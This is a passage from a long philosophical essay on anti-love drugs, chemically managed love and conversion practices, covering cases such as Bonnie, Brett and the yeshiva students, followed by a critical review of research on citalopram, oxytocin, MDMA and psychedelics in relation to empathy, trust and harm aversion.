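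In reply, Long argues that weakness of will threatens autonomy. A person who can't stick to any project she has chosen isn't in control of her own life, and precommitment gives her that control. Banning precommitment would replace the tyranny of the present with what he calls "an anarchy of the self". He also points out that ordinary choices often close off later ones. A man who is too cowardly to ask someone out may lose forever the chance to marry her, and nobody thinks he has tyrannised his future self.

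The reply about steering works for Bonnie, but it may not contradict Brock. If going back to Rob would be weak-willed, her later decision is arguably defective in the way Brock's exception allows. Long and Brock disagree only about cases in which the later desire is a genuine change of mind, and in those cases Long can't appeal to weakness of will without assuming what he has to prove. His point about ordinary choices is even weaker. The timid man loses an opportunity, but he can still want it and learn from the loss. A person who takes an anti-love drug is trying to prevent a future wish that might have helped her discover she was wrong.

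The other objection comes from Mill, who argued in *Principles of Political Economy* against irrevocable decisions about what will be best for oneself in the distant future. He thought we should presume that people know their own interests only when their judgement rests on actual experience, and especially on present experience. On this objection, someone who has just ended a relationship can't know how much she will miss her partner or how empty her life will feel. If she takes the drug now, she binds a later self who would know this as well as everything she knows now.

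Long replies that having more information doesn't guarantee using it well. People give too much weight to recent events, so new loneliness can outweigh older memories of why the relationship had to end. This is fair, but recent events can distort the decision to leave as easily as the decision to return, since a break-up usually follows something upsetting. Long has shown only that the later self isn't automatically the better judge, and he would need a further argument to show that the earlier self is.

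Bonnie can make that argument. She had already been through the apologies, the sweetness and the renewed love several times, and knew how each round ended. Her judgement that she should leave rested on the kind of experience Mill asked for. The objection is much stronger against someone who is leaving for the first time and doesn't know what life apart will be like. It also depends on the decision being irrevocable. A drug that wore off after three months would let her find out what she had missed, but she would lose some of the protection she took it for.

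### Brett's mistake

Long himself gives the best counterexample to the view that people are generally justified in taking anti-love drugs. In his example, Brett has a mostly healthy and fulfilling relationship with Tiffany, who then does something seriously wrong but forgivable. While still angry, he breaks up with her and takes a drug so that he won't want her back. On candid reflection he would have judged that they should stay together, but the drug keeps him from correcting his rash decision.

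From Brett's point of view at the time, his situation is the same as Bonnie's. Each has decided to leave, expects to waver, and wants help to hold firm. Long admits that people are unreliable judges of which of their own preferences are the considered ones, and that outsiders can hardly tell at all. He tentatively suggests that doctors should prescribe anti-love drugs, as they do disulfiram. Another possibility is the "enhancement counsellor" proposed by the philosopher Emma Gordon, a trained professional whose questions would help people work out whether a change fits the values they endorse on reflection.

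It isn't obvious how either professional would recognize that Brett was acting out of anger, since he would probably say with complete conviction that the relationship was over. A compulsory delay might do more good because it would give his anger time to fade. But a delay could fail Bonnie, whose resolve also faded whenever Rob wept. Her history would probably be the most useful evidence. Someone who has wanted to leave after each of five beatings has a settled wish, even if it comes and goes, while someone who has wanted to leave for only a few days may not.

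The 2013 conditions, which require some harm, deal with Brett's case more directly, because his love for Tiffany isn't clearly harmful. Long has no equivalent test. He judges both the love and the resolution to end it by the person's own preferences, and his examples of relationships someone might reasonably resolve to leave include boring ones, so his view is more permissive than that of Earp and colleagues. Boredom might be reason enough to take a safe and reversible drug, but when the drug is permanent, the harm condition usefully protects people who are merely angry.

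### Does the drug falsify the self?

The US President's Council on Bioethics warned in 2003 that drugs for blunting memories might relieve suffering by "falsifying our perception of the world and undermining our true identity". The same objection could apply to an anti-love drug, since it would leave a person with feelings that her own history hadn't produced.

Long answers that Bonnie's wish to leave came before the drug. Both of her desires are her own, and the drug only strengthens one against the other, without introducing anything alien. But this makes the love authentic too, and the drug would suppress it. Authenticity alone therefore can't settle which desire should prevail. The argument also has to assume that a person's true self lies with the desires she endorses on reflection, and Lopez-Cantero's examples cast doubt on that assumption.

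The other half of the Council's complaint, about perception, gives a clearer answer. Because she loved Rob, Bonnie believed him when he said the violence wouldn't happen again. A drug that loosened the bond might help her see him more accurately. Brett's anger, by contrast, hides what is good about Tiffany, and a drug would make that distortion permanent. So whether the drug falsifies a person's view of the world depends on how much the love was already distorting it.

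Earp and colleagues add that people already manage their feelings deliberately. Couples go on holiday or have a massage to feel closer, which releases some of the same brain chemicals that a love drug would supply, and nobody calls the result fake. Similarly, a person who lists her ex's faults to fall out of love is trying to change how she feels. Unlike the list, a pill would not work by giving her reasons. But Bonnie would take the pill because of the excellent reasons she already had to stop loving Rob, which had not been enough on their own.

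Earp and colleagues also question how much authenticity is worth. They say that someone may be authentically sullen and withdrawn, and a couple may still care more about a happy relationship than about authenticity. By the same reasoning, Bonnie could accept that her love was entirely authentic and still want to end it.

### Objections to chemically managed love

The best-known philosophical objections in this area concern drugs that strengthen love. Sven Nyholm set out one of them in *Love Troubles* (2015) and defended it again in *More love troubles* (2024). He asks readers to imagine learning that a partner can stay attached to them only with the help of a biomedical enhancement. He guesses that most people would be disappointed, and would be pleased to learn that their partner didn't need one. He thinks this is because we value love for its own sake, and want our partner to have an inner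 disposition to care about us that lasts through changes in our circumstances and responds to who we are. Attachment produced by a drug isn't a response to us in the way we wanted, and it would end if the supply of the drug did.

Gordon replies that Nyholm confuses what love consists of with what causes it. A football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, even if a good breakfast helped its players do so. In the same way, a person may love someone for who he is even if a drug helped cause that love. Nyholm answers that we do care about the cause. If Cupid's arrow made a stranger adore us, the stranger might sincerely value us for our own sake, but we would rather have won that love by spending time together.

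In their 2016 response to critics, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu rely on a more modest reply from Hichem Naar. Many things besides the beloved contribute to love, including music, lighting, good health and romantic weekends, and a drug could be another. Naar wouldn't want a drug that directly made his partner happy whenever she saw him, but he might accept one that put her in the mood to listen to his stories. *Love and Cause* (Mikalonytė, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) turns this idea into a test, under which an enhancement reduces the value of love only if it substantially replaces the beloved's identity as a cause of the lover's disposition to care. An enhancement that removes something that stopped the lover from seeing the beloved as he really is doesn't reduce that value.

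In *Controlling Love* (2022), Herissone-Kelly argues that couples who revived their attachment with substances such as oxytocin could never be sure that their love was authentic. The drug might produce authentic love, or a state that is neither love nor a basis for it, and they could not tell which.

Nyholm and Herissone-Kelly both explicitly leave anti-love drugs aside, and their objections are much weaker in Bonnie's case. Nyholm is concerned with what the beloved wants from the lover, but Rob has no claim to Bonnie's love, or to her having the right reasons for no longer loving him. Herissone-Kelly's couple took their drug in order to love each other, so they need to know whether what they have is love. Bonnie needs to get out of the house, and it doesn't matter much whether her new indifference is authentic. If it depended on a daily pill, Nyholm's point about brittleness would matter,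 but as a medical problem of making sure she didn't run out.

The uncertainty could trouble someone like Brett, though. A year later, he might wonder whether he feels nothing for Tiffany because the relationship was finished or because he took a drug, and his feelings would no longer help him find out.

### The worry about medicalising love

Medicalisation is the process by which doctors' definitions and practices come to govern experiences once outside medicine. The sociologist John Evans thinks medicine should stay out of love altogether. Nyholm similarly objects that treating love as a medical matter is an "evaluative category mistake" because it turns something we value for itself into a means to health and happiness.

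A defender of anti-love drugs can answer this complaint by saying that love is good in itself but that Bonnie's had become too harmful. People think of friendship as good in itself and still end particular friendships. Earp and colleagues also doubt that people have generally valued love for its own sake. They cite the historian Stephanie Coontz, who reports that people in ancient India considered falling in love before marriage antisocial, and that the Greeks and medieval Europeans considered lovesickness a kind of insanity.

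More practical worries come from the history of medicine. Doctors used to treat same-sex attraction as a disease, and drug companies might one day promote treatments for "commitment phobia" or "hypoactive love disorder", two diagnoses that Earp and colleagues invented as a warning. Treating the individual can also distract from her circumstances. They retell a story about a psychiatrist who asks a patient how her antidepressants are working. She says she feels much better, but she is still married to the same alcoholic and now simply finds him tolerable.

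That story is especially relevant to Bonnie, since a drug that numbed her feelings in general might make Rob easier to live with. Her doctor would have to check whether she was moving towards leaving, because feeling better could mean that she was only finding it easier to stay.

Earp and colleagues reply that medicalisation has good and bad forms. It turned epilepsy from a spiritual affliction into a treatable condition, and it helped to turn abortion from a crime into a medical procedure, although pregnancy isn't a disease. They think treatment should depend on well-being rather than on what counts as a disease, which would also remove much of the incentive to invent illnesses. They also argue that a treatment needn't match the cause of a problem. People whose low mood has social causes may still feel better after a run, and a woman whose troubles come from her marriage might still benefit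 from a drug.

The philosopher Andrew McGee would reserve the word "love" for healthier states and call the rest obsessions. Earp and Savulescu report in *Is there such a thing as a love drug?* that he expects this to reduce concern about both medicalisation and authenticity. It might reassure people, but doctors would then have to decide which attachments count as obsessions, a power close to the one that critics of medicalisation fear. Long's proposal for a prescription has a milder version of the same drawback, since the doctor who protects Brett from his temper must also judge whether a patient's reasons for leaving are good enough.

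Michael Hauskeller thinks defenders of these drugs face a dilemma. If the drugs are powerful, they offer a way to control people from the inside, and if they only nudge feelings in the right direction, a glass of wine or some counselling would do instead. Earp and colleagues reply that a drug's effects can fall between these extremes, as do those of MDMA, which some therapists used in couples counselling into the 1980s. They add that drugs doctors already prescribe, such as antidepressants and the contraceptive pill, may be unintentionally affecting people's relationships.

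This reply is more convincing for love drugs than for anti-love drugs. A couple who want to talk more openly may need only a nudge, but Bonnie had stayed with a man who dislocated her shoulder, so a nudge would probably not have been enough for her. A drug strong enough to help her would be strong enough for others to misuse. Earp and colleagues call for careful regulation to prevent abuse, and the 2020 book proposes making it a crime to give someone such a drug without informed consent. Those rules would deal with a husband who slipped the drug into his wife's drink, but they would be much harder to enforce against one who, like Carl, got his wife to ask for the drug herself.

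## What if the wish to lose a feeling comes from social pressure?

Carl could talk Claire into taking a drug because he had influence over her. A religious community may have far more influence over a man who grew up in it, and may have taught him that loving another man is a sin. Suppose he is a competent adult who has thought about this for years and sincerely wants to lose his attraction to men. If people should be free to act on their considered wishes about their own feelings, it is hard to justify refusing him a drug that worked.

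Psychiatrists have already prescribed libido-suppressing drugs to young men in religious communities, though no existing drug redirects desire from men to women.

### Changing the man or changing the prejudice

Earp and colleagues call it seriously misguided to try to repress same-sex attraction, or attraction to someone of another caste, with drugs or by any other means. They would never allow anyone to force such treatment on another person or use it on a child. They think the supposed harm of these loves comes from social and religious pressure, not from the love itself. They point out that ideas about which loves are dangerous change over time, and that many Americans in the 1950s would have considered interracial love dangerous.

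The clinical psychologist Douglas Haldeman argued in 1994 that nobody should be surprised when gay people want to become heterosexual, because governments, armies, schools and churches all devalued homosexuality and gay people had few role models. He concluded that psychologists should study "what reverses prejudice, not what reverses sexual orientation". This is a powerful argument because prejudice would produce the wish to change even if nothing were wrong with being gay, so the wish is very weak evidence that something is.

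The pressure has continued since 1994. *Sexual orientation and gender identity and expression conversion exposure and their correlates* cites a survey in which two thirds of young LGBTQ Americans said someone had tried to convince them to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. In a Canadian survey from 2020, about 20% of gay, bisexual and other sexual minority men had experienced some attempt of this kind.

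Earp and colleagues accept most of Haldeman's argument. Ideally, they say, the religious man would work through the stigma he has absorbed and find a way to combine his sexuality with his faith. Other people may try to talk him out of the drug, especially if his wish seems to come from ignorance or internalised pressure. But if he has examined all this and still wants to change, they think respect for autonomy requires others to defer to him. An atheist may find his reasons absurd, but they doubt that anyone could show he was incompetent just because he believed in God.

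They support this conclusion with an argument from the gender theorist Kristina Gupta, who thinks sexuality develops through the interaction of internal and external factors and is not a fixed inner essence. She thinks rejecting these technologies in advance would treat sexuality as more natural than it is. On this view, the man may help decide what he becomes. But the external factors in his case include the people who taught him to be ashamed, so it matters how much of the decision is his own.

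The conclusion also fits awkwardly with their harm condition, since they don't think same-sex love is harmful in itself. So their case for deferring to the religious man rests almost entirely on his consent and his higher-order goals.

To show that their rule doesn't favour heterosexuality, Earp and colleagues describe a gay woman who is comfortable with her sexuality, and perhaps in a committed relationship, but falls in love with a man. They think she is equally entitled to reject this love and to use a drug against it. The rule treats this case and the earlier one alike, but the two people's circumstances usually differ. She probably wants to protect a relationship and life she values, and few institutions would punish her for loving a man. The man in the earlier case might have no wish to change if people had not taught him to be ashamed.

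They treat love between castes similarly. They would change the norms over time and leave the lovers' feelings alone. But norms change slowly, and a person may be suffering badly now. They would permit the drug if the suffering is severe enough, even if unjust social pressure is its only cause, as long as the person autonomously asks for the drug.

### The yeshiva students

Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu developed this position in *Brave New Love* (2014), a paper about "high-tech conversion therapy", the use of biotechnology to change someone's sexual orientation. Their main example was a student at a yeshiva, a Jewish religious school, whose attraction to men interfered with his spiritual goals. They argued that concern for his welfare could justify helping him to change, even if he was suffering because he had internalised homophobic norms.

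The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Psychiatric drugs to enhance conformity to religious norms, and conscientious objection* describes a symposium on the Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) community that the Israel Psychiatric Association held in December 2011. Omer Bonne, the director of psychiatry at Hadassah University Hospital, reportedly said there that doctors should sometimes give antidepressants to yeshiva students and married men who were not depressed, because the drugs also suppress the sex drive. Haredi norms forbid masturbation and sex between men. Bonne argued that the medication would prevent conflicts that might make the students depressed, and would help them keep their place in the community, find a match and raise a family.

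In April 2012 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that psychiatrists were prescribing drugs to Haredi patients at the request of rabbis. *Psychiatric drugs become talk of the ultra-Orthodox community* (2012), a follow-up in the same paper, describes the cases of more people who then came forward. A yeshiva supervisor had taken one young man to a psychiatrist after something happened between him and other men. The psychiatrist prescribed antipsychotic and antidepressant drugs without explaining what they were for, and hinted that not taking them would be very dangerous. The young man stopped after a month and went to another psychiatrist, who found no sign of psychosis or depression. In another case, which involved marital discord, a woman refused her pills until people told her that the head of her Hasidic community wanted her to take them.

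The student in *Brave New Love* understands the treatment and chooses it, unlike either of these patients. The reports don't show how many patients had wanted the drugs, because most of Haaretz's witnesses were anonymous and Bonne said he acted on purely professional considerations. But some of the psychiatrists confirmed that rabbis or supervisors were present during examinations. Even a willing student would find it hard to change his mind in front of a man who could affect his studies and his chances of marrying.

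Avinoam Reches, who chaired the Israel Medical Association's ethics committee, said that doctors who helped rabbis shape a person's desires in this way were violating medical ethics, because a doctor should serve only the patient's interests. Bonne could answer that a student who might lose his home, his friends and his prospects has a strong interest in fitting in. The trouble is that this argument gets stronger as the community gets harsher. If the rabbis threatened to expel every student who masturbated, the medical case for the drug would improve even though the students hadn't changed.

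The drugs were also poorly suited to Bonne's purpose, because something that lowers a man's desire for men will probably also lower his desire for a future wife, who may not know he takes it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre also raises the religious objection that if God values the strength to resist temptation, a pill that removes the temptation leaves nothing to resist. The Centre replies that believers already use tricks such as distraction and modest dress, and that a pill seems no different.

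The practice seems to have continued. The Jerusalem Post's *LGBTQ+ groups against chemical castration in hassidic communities* describes a 2019 television investigation that found psychiatrists were giving young Haredim schizophrenia drugs for their side effects. Some of these patients had sexual thoughts or doubts about their faith, and others simply wanted to get a job. In 2021 The Jewish Independent summarised another Haaretz article, about a woman whom gay Orthodox Jews turn to for help and who sometimes prescribes chemical castration.

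### Harm to people who never take the drug

A drug that changed sexual orientation might harm gay people who had no interest in it, even if every patient chose freely. In *Three Harms of “Conversion” Therapy*, Delmas (2014) grants that the yeshiva student might benefit, but argues that nobody should develop the drug. She argues that in a society that favours heterosexuality, its existence would harm sexual minorities in three ways.

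One harm of an effective conversion drug is that gay people could be pressured to take it. Many people tolerate homosexuality because they think gay people can't help it, just as nobody can help the colour of their skin. If such a drug existed, relatives and clergy would lose this reason for tolerance, and even those who meant well might urge a gay person to take it. In *Born this way?*, Vierra and Earp also warn that high-tech conversion could undermine gay rights, so Earp, who co-wrote *Brave New Love*, shares at least part of this worry.

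Delmas next argues that gay people would have to justify themselves. She quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who observed that once a person knows he has a choice, his failure to choose counts against him. Other people would see a gay man who didn't take the drug as gay by choice, and could ask him for his reasons.

The remaining harm arises even if everyone who converts acts sensibly. In an oppressive society, converting might improve a person's life, but each person who did so would leave behind a smaller and more exposed minority. Delmas takes the idea from Ann Cudd, who calls it "oppression by choice" and applies it to women who leave paid work to look after their children. Each woman may be choosing her best option, but together the choices make things worse for women as a group.

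One objection to the argument about tolerance is that gay people deserve respect whether or not they can change. People can change their religion, but most liberals don't think this makes it acceptable to demand that they do. Delmas could agree and still be right, since she is predicting how prejudiced people would behave. Her argument about oppression by choice doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the origins of homosexuality, and it seems the strongest of the three.

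A version of her argument applies to Bonnie. If an anti-love drug existed, people who already ask abused women why they don't leave could start asking why they don't take the pill. But that harm seems smaller than the benefit of getting women like Bonnie away from men like Rob, and women who escaped would not strengthen prejudice against those who stayed.

Delmas returned to the subject with Sean Aas in 2018. Bradfield (2021), in *Sexual identity or religious freedom*, summarises their argument, which compares the present world with one that has achieved full sexual equality. In the equal world, they think, adults could permissibly change their orientation and would gain some autonomy from being able to. For example, two heterosexual friends of the same sex might want to fall in love with each other. In the present world, Delmas and Aas think the harm to sexual minorities as a group is a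 reason to keep orientation outside people's control, even though some individuals would benefit. Their objection therefore depends on the circumstances in which people would use the drug, and would no longer apply if those improved enough.

*Brave New Love* answers this by asking how much of their own well-being people today should have to give up for society's future progress. Bradfield finds this compelling. He compares the treatment to care for wounded soldiers, which may send them back into battle but doesn't amount to supporting the war. But the comparison leaves out Delmas's point, because treating one soldier doesn't put pressure on healthy people to have the same operation.

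Bradfield would allow a safe and effective treatment only when a person was in severe distress, nothing else would help, and the practitioner was independent of any religious organisation. He admits these requirements may be hard to meet. He also extends the exception to children too young to consent, if their parents ask for it. He wants to spare them rejection and the fear of damnation, but here the considered wish belongs to the parents, who are often the people whose rejection the child fears. Earp and colleagues rule out any use on children, which is a much more defensible position.

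### Conversion practices and the law

All this concerns an imagined treatment that is safe and works. Real conversion practices have included talk therapy, exorcism, electric shocks and hormones, and *Conversion practices in Aotearoa New Zealand* also lists castration and lobotomy. Bradfield calls them discredited and reports that they can lead to depression, self-harm, substance abuse and suicide. The size of the effect is hard to measure. Nobody could ethically assign people to conversion at random, and people whose families reject them are probably more likely both to go through it and to be depressed anyway. Even so, conversion practices have no proven benefit to weigh against the risk.

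On 31 March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. SCOTUSblog reported that the Court held that the ban discriminates against the views she expresses in talk therapy, and told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test it hinted the ban would fail. Chiles prescribed no medication, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*, so the ruling doesn't directly protect a doctor who tries to change a patient with drugs. By December, Ex-Gay Watch was reporting that states had begun to rewrite their laws in response.

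Bans are spreading elsewhere. In November 2026 Tasmania was about to become the sixth Australian jurisdiction with one, according to The Queenslander. Cortright (2026) reported that the British government has published a draft ban for England and Wales, with penalties including five-year prison sentences. The campaign group Gendered Intelligence says the draft has no loophole for consent. If the draft becomes law in that form, a competent adult's request would not make the treatment legal, the opposite of what Earp and colleagues concluded.

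### Where the wish came from

A wish can still count if society produced it, since nearly everyone learns their values from other people. Bonnie's wish to leave Rob probably came partly from growing up in a country that condemns wife-beating, and that is no reason to ignore it.

It is more useful to ask how much of the reason for the wish would remain without the social pressure. Even if nobody had an opinion about Bonnie's marriage, Rob would still be dislocating her shoulder. But most couples who suffer for loving across castes would have no reason to want a cure if nobody disapproved. A married man who wants to stop falling for a colleague is somewhere in between. Earp and colleagues note Gupta's warning that strict norms about monogamy could drive people to use neurotechnology to conform. Without those norms, the married man might worry less, but he would still have made a promise to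 his wife, and she would still be hurt if he broke it.

This question doesn't settle the religious man's case, because he may say his reason is God's disapproval, which would remain even if every rabbi and neighbour approved of him. Someone who doesn't share his faith will think he is mistaken, but that is a disagreement about religion, and nobody can resolve it by examining how sincere he is or how long he has reflected. His second-order desire to lose his attraction to men doesn't show that the attraction is bad, or that he would be wise to remove it.

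The question also doesn't settle what a person should do while the pressure lasts. A woman whose brothers have threatened to kill her for loving a man of another caste is in as much danger as Bonnie, and a drug that ended her love might save her life. But the man she loves, unlike the man who hurts Bonnie, has done nothing wrong, and her brothers would get what they wanted. If she had no safe way out, she might still be right to take the drug, much as she might be right to hand her money to a robber.

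The permanence of the drug's effects matters more in such cases than in Bonnie's, because communities sometimes change their minds. An opinion piece published by the Jewish news agency JTA in April 2026 welcomed a new rabbinic statement acknowledging the harm of conversion therapy, but called it only a beginning. A student who had permanently removed his attraction to men to satisfy his rabbis would gain little if they later came to accept gay students.

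## Can drugs raise empathy or lower aggression?

Some psychiatrists gave yeshiva students antidepressants to suppress desire, and researchers have also tested whether these drugs make people less willing to hurt each other. In the laboratory, a single dose can change how people judge certain moral dilemmas and how they treat a stranger when money is at stake. People also report more empathy while under the influence of MDMA and some psychedelics. The evidence on real violence is weaker, although the Australian trial of sertraline found a possible effect on domestic violence.

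A drug could change what someone feels toward other people, what she judges to be right, or what she does, without changing the other two. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* (2024), for example, found that using a drug to reduce people's negative emotions affected their moral choices but not their moral judgements of harm. Most experiments measure only one or two of the three.

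### Serotonin and the reluctance to harm

In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an SSRI, and asked them to judge dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one worker. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Either action would kill one person and save five, but people are much less likely to accept the push.

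*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that the volunteers were less likely to approve of harming one person to save many on citalopram than on a placebo or on atomoxetine, a drug that acts on noradrenaline. The difference appeared only in emotionally vivid dilemmas like the push, and it came almost entirely from volunteers who had scored high on an empathy questionnaire. If that pattern is real, citalopram would do least for the people whose indifference to others is the problem. But only 24 people took part, according to the medical publisher NEJM, so the comparison between more and less empathic volunteers rests on about a dozen people in each group.

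The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. People usually refuse offers below about 30% of the total, although a purely selfish responder would accept anything above zero. On citalopram the volunteers refused less often, and changes in how fair they thought the offers were could not explain this. Lowering serotonin had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment. Researchers at Cambridge gave volunteers a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin. Scientific American reported that 82% of them then refused a 20% share, compared with 67% of people with normal serotonin.

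It is hard to tell from this game which motive had changed. People might refuse less often because they had become more reluctant to harm the proposer, who loses money when an offer is refused, or because they had merely stopped minding unfairness and so would no longer give up their own money to punish it. Siegel and Crockett favoured the first explanation, and suggested that serotonin makes people put more value on what happens to others. They cited brain scans in which people with lowered serotonin showed a weaker response to fair offers in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward.

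Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) tested the idea more directly in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, by measuring how much money people would give up to prevent an electric shock. They adjusted the shock for each participant until it was mildly painful but tolerable. Participants then made 172 choices between options that paid them different amounts of money and delivered different numbers of shocks, either to them or to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out, so any choice could turn out to be real. Of the 89 people in this part of the study, some took 30 mg of citalopram and the rest took a placebo.

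The researchers summed up each person's reluctance to cause pain in a number between 0 and 1, which they called κ (kappa). Leaving out an adjustment for the extra weight people give to losses, the value of switching from one option to the other was:

(1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money and Δs is the number of extra shocks. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, while someone with a κ close to 1 would give up a lot of money to prevent a single shock. Each participant had one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger.

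On placebo, participants priced a shock to themselves at 35p and a shock to the stranger at 44p, so they were already more willing to spare the stranger than themselves. Citalopram raised these prices to 60p and 73p. Over the whole session, people on the drug chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger. Their pain thresholds were no different. The drug wasn't just making them slower to act on impulse either, because in some trials they had to act to reduce the pain.

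Citalopram changed people's behavior by a fairly large amount. But it raised how much money they would give up to prevent their own pain about as much as it did for a stranger's, so it's unlikely that they had come to care more about the stranger in particular. Crockett and colleagues concluded that serotonin has a general effect on how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones. This is a retreat from the proposal Siegel and Crockett made two years earlier.

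Other experiments on serotonin give mixed results. Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, gave 41 volunteers either 20 mg of citalopram or a placebo before a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players who cooperate share the points, a player who betrays a cooperator takes them all, and two who betray each other get nothing. People on citalopram cooperated about 20 percentage points more often, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 37. Siegel and Crockett describe a similar result after two weeks of citalopram. Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015), in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, gave 47 people extra tryptophan or a placebo for six days and found no significant effect on the ultimatum game, with a trend opposite to what the theory predicts.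 This result does not support the theory, but it is not a failed replication of the citalopram result, because tryptophan may not act on the brain as an SSRI does.

Most of these experiments used a single dose, which makes their results hard to apply. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* points out that one dose of an SSRI, unlike a long course, can paradoxically lower serotonin in some of the areas where it normally acts. A volunteer's response within hours may therefore be a poor guide to how a patient would respond to long-term treatment.

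### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin became famous as a trust drug in 2005, when Kosfeld, Fehr and colleagues had people inhale it before playing the trust game. In the game, an investor decides how much money to hand to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to return. Investors on oxytocin handed over more than investors on placebo.

The result inspired many similar experiments, but some of the researchers later failed to replicate their own findings. In one experiment, people put private information in an envelope for the experimenter, and could show distrust by sealing it or by sealing and taping it. People on oxytocin seemed far more trusting, but Lane and colleagues reported in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (2015) that the effect had disappeared. According to the magazine Discover, one possible reason is that the replications were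 double-blind, which ruled out a bias that might have affected the original. Discover also reported that almost everyone on placebo sealed and taped the envelope in the original experiment, while hardly anyone on placebo did so in the replications. Nobody has explained that difference, which could account for the original effect even if oxytocin did nothing.

By then the other evidence linking oxytocin to trust also looked weak. Measurements of oxytocin in blood had technical flaws, and large genetic studies had found no consistent associations.

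In 2020, researchers ran a much better test of oxytocin in the trust game. *Oxytocin and Trust*, their account of the study, describes a fully anonymous version and one in which participants first sat at a table together, as in the original experiment. Oxytocin had no effect on trust in the second version, which was their main test. Kroll and colleagues then ran their own replication with 211 people and combined the results with data from 321 people in the 2020 study. They again found no effect, and the combined data indicated that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories.

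In the anonymous version of the 2020 study, oxytocin appeared to increase trust among people who were not very trusting to begin with, but the researchers found this only by looking through the data afterwards. For *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (2026), Vogt, Bengart and colleagues registered this hypothesis in advance and recruited 359 men with low scores on a trust questionnaire. Those on oxytocin handed over about 15% more money than those on placebo. When the researchers added 219 similar people from an earlier study, the difference was 16.9%.

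The 2026 experiment is the best evidence so far that oxytocin affects trust. Ernst Fehr, who worked on both it and the 2005 experiment, calls the effect selective in the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*. The new experiment recruited no trusting men, so that claim depends on a comparison with other studies. The less trusting men in the experiment did not respond more strongly than the rest, though they might be expected to if low trust were what made the drug work. Kroll and colleagues also found no sign that a person's initial level of trust made a difference. An independent group should repeat the experiment with both trusting and less trusting people before anyone relies on the result.

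Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with caring about others. Fehr suggests that oxytocin could strengthen the expectation that a stranger will cooperate, or reduce the fear of being cheated. Either change would lead an investor to hand over more money without becoming any less selfish. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* (2024) provides some evidence of a more moral effect. It reports that oxytocin made people less willing to do harm, and attributes this to stronger guilt and shame.

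In a series of experiments, the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that oxytocin increased altruism toward members of a person's own group and defensive aggression toward outsiders. The finding on aggression has held up less well than the one on altruism. *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, a 2022 review that De Dreu co-wrote, concludes that oxytocin makes people like their own group more but does not change their feelings about other groups. In one of the experiments it describes, Dutch participants given oxytocin expressed more liking for Dutch people. A meta-analysis cited in *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* found that oxytocin also increased trust in the in-group and did not change trust in the out-group.

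Outsiders may also benefit in some circumstances. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance* (2022) found that, after friendly feedback from members of another group, participants on oxytocin liked and cooperated with them more. Its explanation is that De Dreu's experiments put groups in competition, and that oxytocin makes people more sensitive to both good and bad social cues. That would fit both sets of results, but it would also fit almost any other result, so it needs a test in which the same people meet both friendly and hostile outsiders.

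### MDMA, psychedelics and paracetamol

MDMA, the main ingredient of ecstasy, produces the clearest changes in feeling. *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”* (Preller and Vollenweider, 2019) reviews the controlled experiments. In several of them, people looked at photographs of others in emotional situations, rated how concerned and how stirred they felt, and tried to identify what the person in the photograph was feeling. MDMA raised the emotional ratings at doses of 75 mg and 125 mg. One study of men who took 100 mg found no effect, but a pooled analysis of several experiments confirmed the increase, particularly for photographs of positive emotion. Psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, also raised the ratings, as did LSD at 200 micrograms but not at 100.

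This is the most often repeated finding about drugs and empathy, but the test does not separate empathy from compassion. It combines ratings of concern, which is close to compassion, with ratings of arousal, which a person might feel without wishing anyone well. Participants can also rate themselves as deeply concerned about a stranger in a photograph without having to help him.

The drugs mostly did not change how well people identified feelings from the photographs, though LSD made them worse at it. In several experiments, people on 100 mg or more of MDMA were worse at recognising fear or anger in faces. Someone on MDMA might therefore share a friend's happiness more fully but miss another person's fear. Preller and Vollenweider think this weaker recognition could be useful in therapy, since people who notice less hostility may find it easier to approach others.

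MDMA and psilocybin don't seem to change moral judgement, at least at the doses researchers have tried. Neither 75 mg of MDMA nor a moderate dose of psilocybin affected people's answers to moral dilemmas, although citalopram did. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. When people divided money between themselves and others, 75 mg of MDMA had no effect, but in another study men made more altruistic choices after taking the drug.

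In *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* (2018), Gabay, Carhart-Harris and colleagues gave 20 men 100 mg of MDMA on one day and a placebo on another. On MDMA, the odds that the men would refuse an unfair offer were 0.57 times the odds on placebo. They also made more generous offers. When the men decided on behalf of a third person, the odds of refusal were 0.68 times the placebo odds, a drop that narrowly missed significance. The researchers took the lack of a significant effect to mean that MDMA changed how the men treated someone they were dealing with directly, but not their view of fairness. With 20 participants, the difference between the two cases may well be due to chance.

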